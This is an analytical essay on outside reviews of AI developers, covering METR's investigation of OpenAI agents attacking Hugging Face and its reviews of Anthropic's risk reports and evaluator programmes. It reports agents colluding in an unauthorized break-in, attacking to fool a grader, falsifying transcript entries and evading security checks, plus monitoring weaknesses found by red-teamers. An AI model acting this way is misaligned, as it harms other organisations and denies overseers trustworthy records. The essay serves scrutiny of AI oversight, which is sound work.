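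OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. This is a useful safeguard, though readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

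### How the sample grew

The investigators first arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these, and about 200 later ones, by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. Such a search is likely to miss anything the company has not yet noticed. The investigators asked for broader data and received the full copy of the message board late on their last day.

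The outside investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were. On 3 August they proposed a wider set of data, but also offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer to continue, saying that a complete set would require substantial extra time.

During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who had written only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts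 contained roughly 30 per cent of agent activity.

OpenAI shared this result on 12 August and invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set of transcripts. This time it selected them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the investigators linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the new set, and concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one unlinked message in 100, the missing share could be nearly 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches, so the investigators estimated that the set contained a bit over 90 per cent of the board's activity.

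The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed them. The investigators also pieced together the order of events and the agents' larger joint projects.

This episode is stronger evidence for outside review than the correction of Anthropic's first account, because it is unclear what prompted that correction. The outside investigators questioned the sample, measured its gaps and told OpenAI, which repeated the measurement, then supplied most of the missing data. OpenAI might have collected the fuller set anyway for its own inquiry, but on 3 August it had preferred to go ahead without it.

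### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so reading that much of each of 1,300 transcripts would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people with six days on site therefore had to delegate most of the reading.

The investigators used agents based on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts, label behaviour and pick out extracts for people to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis on some subjects, including how the agents under investigation had evaded automated security checks.

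The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that other errors remained.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

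Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT‑5.6 Sol lied about the transcripts it read, but were not confident that they would have detected it. This is a weakness because Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity during the incident. Having another company's model read a random subset of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

The investigators needed AI readers, however, to finish the work in the time they had. Their best-supported findings are the ones people could check directly, such as the text of a message or the order of two events. Findings that depend on thousands of judgements by Sol, such as how often agents tried to deceive people, deserve less confidence.

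### What the outside report added

OpenAI had already described the message board at Black Hat, but the outside report revealed that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

The figure of 700 rests on Sol's labels, which may contain errors. It includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for example by looking for leaked credentials, so it is not a count of the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems. Participation would still be widespread if the figure were off by 100 or 200. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

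The report also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking in its datasets for answers to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers about two days before the attack. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it.

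OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In its summary, OpenAI called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents were still attacking days after they had the correct answers, because of what they believed about the grader. The summary is closer to the outside finding.

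The remedy depends on why the agents attacked. If they had attacked only to get answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that already have the answers and still break into another company's systems to deceive a grader are a harder problem. Chains of thought provide some of the evidence for this motive, but the timing is firmer evidence, because the agents already had the answers when they attacked, and a need for answers cannot easily explain that.

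Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

The two reports appear to conflict on which records the agents altered. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The entries were all small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. But OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the outside report before publishing its own, and it should have explained the discrepancy. Every later inquiry into these models, including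 OpenAI's own, depends on knowing which records the agents could alter.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI called the outside work "an independent investigation", but the investigators were more guarded. They wrote that they were aware during their work that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They acknowledged that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

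The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive claims, as distinct from those choices about presentation. They pointed out that OpenAI had answered their questions very openly and supplied more data when asked. They had also tested how complete the data were and published the terms and main limits of their work. These are good reasons to believe the findings about the period they covered. They are less reassuring about the choice of emphasis, because the investigators may have underestimated their own bias, as Moore and colleagues' advisers did.

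Critics argued that no other industry would call such a review independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the questions, and supplied the data and computing credits. It could also cut text from the investigators' report and decline to invite them back. The critics thought OpenAI got credit for openness without accepting the scrutiny that should come with it. Some wanted a neutral body with legal powers to investigate instead.

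Defenders of the arrangement replied that voluntary access, granted only weeks after the attack, had revealed facts that nobody else could supply. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems but not what the agents had written to each other, and journalists could see neither. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent, but their praise carries limited weight because they hope to be invited again.

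The critics are right to question the label "independent". "Outside" describes the review better, because OpenAI controlled access and had a large say over publication. That control doesn't make the findings worthless or flattering. The review reported that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack and that none had warned a person, which a company seeking only good publicity would hardly have wanted reported.

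The stronger criticism is that OpenAI kept an important question out of scope. In July, METR had proposed examining, among other questions, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement left this out. OpenAI's later notices to other organisations showed that the question mattered. Readers of the August reports could have taken the attack on Hugging Face for an isolated incident, and the outside investigators had no authority to check whether it was.

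Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when OpenAI refused to widen the scope. Withdrawing would have avoided applying the word "independent" to a review whose scope OpenAI had limited, but it would have meant losing the facts about the number of agents, their motive and the altered records. Threatening to withdraw might still have been useful, because OpenAI had announced the review on 29 July and would have had to explain why it ended early. This gave the investigators some bargaining power from the first visit. In the following weeks they obtained much more data, but the dates and the seven questions stayed the same.

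## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work at OpenAI was a single investigation, so it is hard to tell how typical its terms and findings were. METR has a longer record with Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic periodically assesses how dangerous its current models are and argues for its conclusions. Readers can compare those conclusions with METR's, which are based on much the same evidence.

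Unlike a postmortem, a risk report doesn't have to follow a failure. In both, the developer judges its own models and benefits from finding them safe. The first three outside reviews dealt mainly with models that customers were using, while the last two also covered models that ran only inside Anthropic.

Anthropic committed to regular risk reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company plans a report every three to six months but promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews by outsiders.

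### What METR accepted and what it criticised

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | Access and publication terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk low, but some claims imprecise or overconfident | Unredacted drafts and further non-public evidence | Anthropic and METR both revised their texts several times |
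| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, but several supporting claims weak | Unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic sent METR a second version on 3 March |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Risk very low | Agreed, but the report did not adequately support it | Some non-public materials | Anthropic planned changes, but METR still found the support inadequate |
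| October 2026: misalignment in models up to mid-July | Risk low | Agreed, with doubts about the method | Internal report only; Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | METR made minor changes to its review |
| November 2026: automated research by models up to mid-July | Risk low, research not yet twice as fast | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Private report, internal data and interviews; Anthropic could redact | Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis |

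The October 2025 review was a trial run. Anthropic had argued that its models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed mainly about reasoning that the model does not write out. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but did not say precisely which tasks it meant. METR thought the claim did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, and that the model could in theory misbehave by something like instinct, without writing out a plan. METR considered this unlikely in a model with such limited capabilities. It also compared the public report with the unredacted one and found the redactions justified on balance.

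By March 2026 the doubts had grown. METR's main concern was Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6's alignment. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more. The review (METR, 2026) drew on Anthropic's documents, METR's own measurements of the model's abilities, and early results from tests METR had not yet released.

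METR added that its confidence depended partly on customers having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against a common and conspicuous fault, but weak evidence against a rare or hidden one. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's machine during a security test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. METR's statement was accurate because the break-in did not happen in public use, but the case shows that an absence of known incidents can prove little.

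Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model in February. METR's agreement in March therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was safe, but not the claim that Anthropic had good enough grounds for saying so at launch.

### A correct conclusion without adequate support

METR's May review showed the widest gap between a conclusion and the argument for it. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

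The sample size matters. If all 15 employees in a hypothetical survey said that a model could not replace a junior researcher, the share of all employees who think it could might still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if all employees agreed, they could be wrong about the model.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no" in a small survey, where a single answer can matter. The mistake probably favoured Anthropic's conclusion, since a "no" would normally mean that the model couldn't do the work. It looks more like carelessness than concealment, because Anthropic had given METR the material that exposed it. A more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it completely.

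METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

On 8 May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report. The original review covered the section as first written, and the updated review took account of the changes Anthropic planned. METR recommended the original review to readers. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, so the planned changes did not fix the main weakness.

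Publishing both versions also let readers see the report that the reviewer first received. If a developer corrects its report before the review appears and publishes only the corrected version, its original work can look better than it was. Anyone estimating how often developers make mistakes when they assess themselves needs the original version.

Some of METR's criticisms seem to have had an effect later. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic look for earlier signs of progress in AI research, and in August Anthropic discussed how far AI had sped up its own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, among the limitations of its case on misalignment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a problem METR had raised in March. But the changes may have had other causes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), newer models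 had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, so the company needed other evidence anyway.

### Faults that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It published the report three weeks after discovering that its models had broken into real organisations.

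Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice a gap in its safeguard classifiers that lasted eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the disclosure led the company to retroactively raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon, though to no higher than "low". The earlier rating had therefore assumed better protection than Anthropic had in place.

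To check the new rating, an outsider would need to know how many requests passed through during the gap and how many of those were dangerous. Anthropic may be unable to answer fully. If the 30-day deletion rule that Ezell and colleagues described applied here, Anthropic would have deleted the conversations that the classifiers missed before any others.

This disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders had little chance of finding the gap themselves. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to admit to so many. He added that this assumed Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones.

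The gap also shows a limit of reviewing documents. METR's spring review covered automated research, not weapons, but even a review of the weapons section would probably have missed the fault if Anthropic's staff thought the classifiers were working. To find it, a reviewer would have had to test the safeguards directly, for example by sending known dangerous requests through every product and checking which ones the classifiers stopped.

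#### The case on misalignment

In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if the first two claims were wrong. Some supporting claims are weaker. For example, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced unknown misalignment throughout their behaviour.

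Several moderate claims can add up to a strong case if they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous fault 30 per cent of the time. If the checks were independent, all three would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the model fools all three by recognising that it is being tested, they could all miss it up to 30 per cent of the time. Whether models recognise tests is therefore central to the whole argument, not just to one set of results.

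Claude, the model being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Such a review might catch errors of logic or arithmetic, but it adds little independence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not check most of the facts behind it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized the review as challenging the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

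Anthropic could have blocked METR's review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto could allow mild reviews and block harsh ones, so the public cannot assume that the reviews it sees are typical. METR expected different terms in future.

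### The November assessment of research speed

In its next project, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was greatly speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Such a speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is nearly 140 days of work, compared with 18 for the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

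Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, records of how much code its teams wrote, and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR and helped with the analysis. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

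The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it does not cover every reasonable way to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices it made. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

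Including Anthropic's latest internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, according to thezvi. He thought that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. Outsiders could not have settled the question without access to unreleased models.

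METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but was not confident about this because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

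Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which people or software can grade easily. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that messier work might not have sped up as much.

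METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. This makes the result somewhat more believable.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's November figure measures something different, so it does not contradict the system card, and other widely quoted figures differ from both.

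| Source | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | Pace of progress | Pace before AI assistance | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Acceleration attributable to AI | Pace before AI assistance | No sustained doubling |
| METR, November | Growth in test scores, from all causes | Growth before October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Polls of Anthropic staff | Self-reported productivity | The same work without AI | About 12 |
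| Kwa, July | Output of one researcher using AI to write code | Output before such tools | More than 2 |

The last two figures are the furthest from the threshold. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The ratings came from informal Slack polls, and METR had warned in May that such answers are hard to interpret. Even if the figure is right, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

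METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. He noted that others at METR disagreed. Neither figure measures how quickly the models themselves improve.

METR's estimate of 1.9 does measure that, but it includes acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would be compatible with the September system card, which thezvi says estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. On the same assumption, AI alone would have doubled the pace of progress if total progress were 2.25 times as fast. That figure is inside METR's interval, so AI may already have doubled the pace.

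The baselines also differ, but correcting for this would raise the estimate rather than lower it. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress before AI helped, but its researchers were already using AI during METR's comparison period. As a hypothetical example, if AI had made them 15 per cent faster in those years, the 1.7 would rise to almost 2. The evidence is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

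#### The early warning threshold

METR reached a similar conclusion about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report, which differed in tone from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two"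 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out a doubt that mattered a great deal with an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2. An estimate that close deserves extra scrutiny, as do the Gujarat pollution readings just below the legal limit. A single case doesn't establish a pattern, and nothing suggests that Anthropic altered its figures.

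Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her organisation. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic nevertheless released Mythos 5.2 within days of METR's report, without declaring the threshold crossed. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not make that judgement with confidence after METR's findings.

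He is right about the confidence, although METR's estimate included a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2. An early warning is also meant to prompt action before the danger is certain. If a company waits until it is sure that the rate of progress has doubled, the warning will come late, because measuring that rate takes months. When the best estimate is close to the threshold and the interval extends well beyond it, it is safer to act as though the models have crossed the threshold.

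Anthropic defined this threshold, measured its own position against it and decided whether it had crossed it. It had also revised the definition since its February report, which makes the two reports harder to compare. The change may have been justified, but whenever a developer changes a threshold it is approaching, a reviewer should apply both the old and new definitions.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

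METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in the public version, but at Anthropic's request it removed most of the evidence it had found most informative for those conclusions. It could say that Anthropic had requested redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

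Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

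This argument is stronger than an appeal to trade secrets alone. A description of the methods that made Anthropic's research faster might well help its rivals speed up theirs. Only METR and Anthropic know what the company removed, so it's less clear that the argument applies to all of it. The safety and commercial reasons also support the same redactions, so readers cannot tell how much each one mattered in the decision.

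METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt thezvi's suggestion that the redacted material makes a stronger case than the public material does. It might, but another expert could read the same material and reach a milder conclusion.

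Anthropic could let a second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality terms, read the full 100 pages and publish only whether they agreed with METR. That would show how much the conclusion depended on METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors. thezvi proposed instead that Congress demand the full report.

That Anthropic published the main conclusion is also weaker evidence of its candour than it first appears. Chan and Huamani reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding also supported the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But it could also attract regulation, so Anthropic's interests were mixed. Disclosing an unexplained fault in a product on sale would be stronger evidence of candour.

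### One reviewer and one unusually open company

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. Anthropic may have judged the risk correctly each time, or METR may have been too lenient with a company it depended on for access. The agreement alone cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can later events, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was very low or several times higher.

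METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement because other people can often check them, as they can with a miscounted survey response. METR also said publicly that Anthropic had failed to support a conclusion and might have crossed a threshold it said it had not reached. METR probably would not have published either criticism if it cared only about being invited back.

All five reviews came from the same organisation, so they don't measure the reviewer's errors. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed on about one in four, and judgements about catastrophic risk are probably less consistent. If two organisations reviewed the same section before seeing each other's work, readers could see how much a verdict depends on the reviewer.

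The reviews are an even weaker guide to other developers. Anthropic chose to write long risk reports, show METR unredacted versions and let it publish criticism. A company with worse safeguards or weaker arguments would have more reason to refuse. If anything, the faults METR found at Anthropic suggest that self-assessments no outsider has read contain similar ones, but five reviews of one company that volunteered cannot show how common they are. OpenAI and xAI have also given METR access for other work, and repeated reviews of the same kind at those companies would provide a useful comparison.

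## Contracts and laws that set the terms of outside review

Anthropic's agreement with METR gave it the right to block METR's October review of its risk report. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced broader programmes for outside reviewers and published some of the terms. Readers can now compare who chooses the reviewers, who pays them, and who controls access and publication.

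### Who chooses the reviewers, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own outside reviewers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

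Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than most. It says that donations provide most of its money and that it refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. That rule matters because such employees often own shares in their employers. METR also reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could stay funded without the goodwill of any one developer.

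The operational part is harder to meet. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's laptops, offices and models, and no reviewer could examine unreleased models without similar help from the developer. But Anthropic could end the arrangement, and METR would then lose access that much of its work depends on. Accenture, by contrast, earns its income from fees and sells services to many large companies. Readers of a review by such a firm need to know who pays for it and what other business the firm does with the developer.

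Apollo Research, which has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their safeguards. Its experience should help it spot problems faster, but it may also find it awkward to criticise methods it helped to test. Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. It will help to monitor and debug training runs, and although it will also publish findings, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

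Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's programme has rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Both developers still choose their own reviewers. Removing that choice was one of the changes made in the Gujarat trial. A common fund could pay for AI reviews and assign them at random, but so few organisations are qualified that the reviewer would often be one that already worked for the developer. METR, for example, has teams or projects at both companies.

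### How much the reviewers can see

In July 2026, METR set out what investigators would need after a serious incident. Besides the access to models, transcripts, staff and training data described earlier, its proposal includes questions for them to ask: which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. The Decoder reports that METR also suggested narrower initial investigations, which could give the public the basic facts before a full inquiry finished.

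In July, this two-stage design would have let Anthropic immediately publish what its models did and investigate the cause more slowly, instead of issuing a diagnosis that it had to correct. But the way the proposal selects cases is a weak point. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at large developers acted against their users' intentions, and it wanted full investigations only for the worst. If the developer rates the severity of its own incidents, it also decides which ones outsiders examine. A reviewer should at least see the complete incident log and be able to pick some incidents that the developer rated as minor.

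Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives access beyond a single incident. Six METR employees have tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. In August, by contrast, the investigators at OpenAI had to ask for each set of data. Reviewers who can search for themselves are more likely to find things the company did not think to show them.

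METR is the only reviewer with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of reviewer access. SecureBio and others in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier reviewers see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can truthfully call both METR's and SecureBio's work outside review, although it can block publication only of SecureBio's. Anyone citing a review should therefore say which tier it came from.

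OpenAI gives reviewers access according to the needs of each assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, with "scoped rules of access". The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models used inside OpenAI have not attempted it, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved during training, along with relevant training data, test results and flagged behaviour.

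The third claim, that no model has attempted subversion inside the company, tests whether this is enough. To support it, Apollo would need to search all the relevant records, or a random sample large enough to catch rare cases. Records chosen by OpenAI could reveal attempts but couldn't rule them out. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem, and their conclusions changed when they received a fuller set of records.

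Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought the four organisations were good choices but agreed that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

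They are right about the pledge, since an employee doing safety work would not normally be limited to the material for four claims. It is less clear whether narrower access makes the reviews much worse. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Limited access may be enough for such specific questions, but it is poorly suited to investigating a fault after release, because nobody knows at the start where the cause is.

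Small teams with a specific target have already found weaknesses in developers' monitoring systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and in October METR reported that they had also found a number of new weaknesses. These findings are useful because both companies rely on this kind of monitoring to detect misbehaviour, but we don't know how many weaknesses the reviewers missed.

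Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and, like two auditors in a large computer network, to find real problems in the areas it had time to reach. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff.

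His criticism is fair if anyone treats a review by six people as proof that the whole company is sound. Still, six people working for four months, as in Apollo's case, put in about 500 working days, far more than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. That is enough for a serious inquiry into one or two faults. If reviewers also publish what share of the records they examined, readers can judge how much they could have missed.

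Both programmes focus more on models inside the company than on released products. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. This makes sense because unreleased models caused much of the damage over the summer, and outsiders have no other way to examine them. But a fault like GPT‑4o's flattery could appear in ChatGPT without being covered by any of Apollo's four claims.

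### Who decides what the public reads

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of METR's October review, over which Anthropic held a veto.

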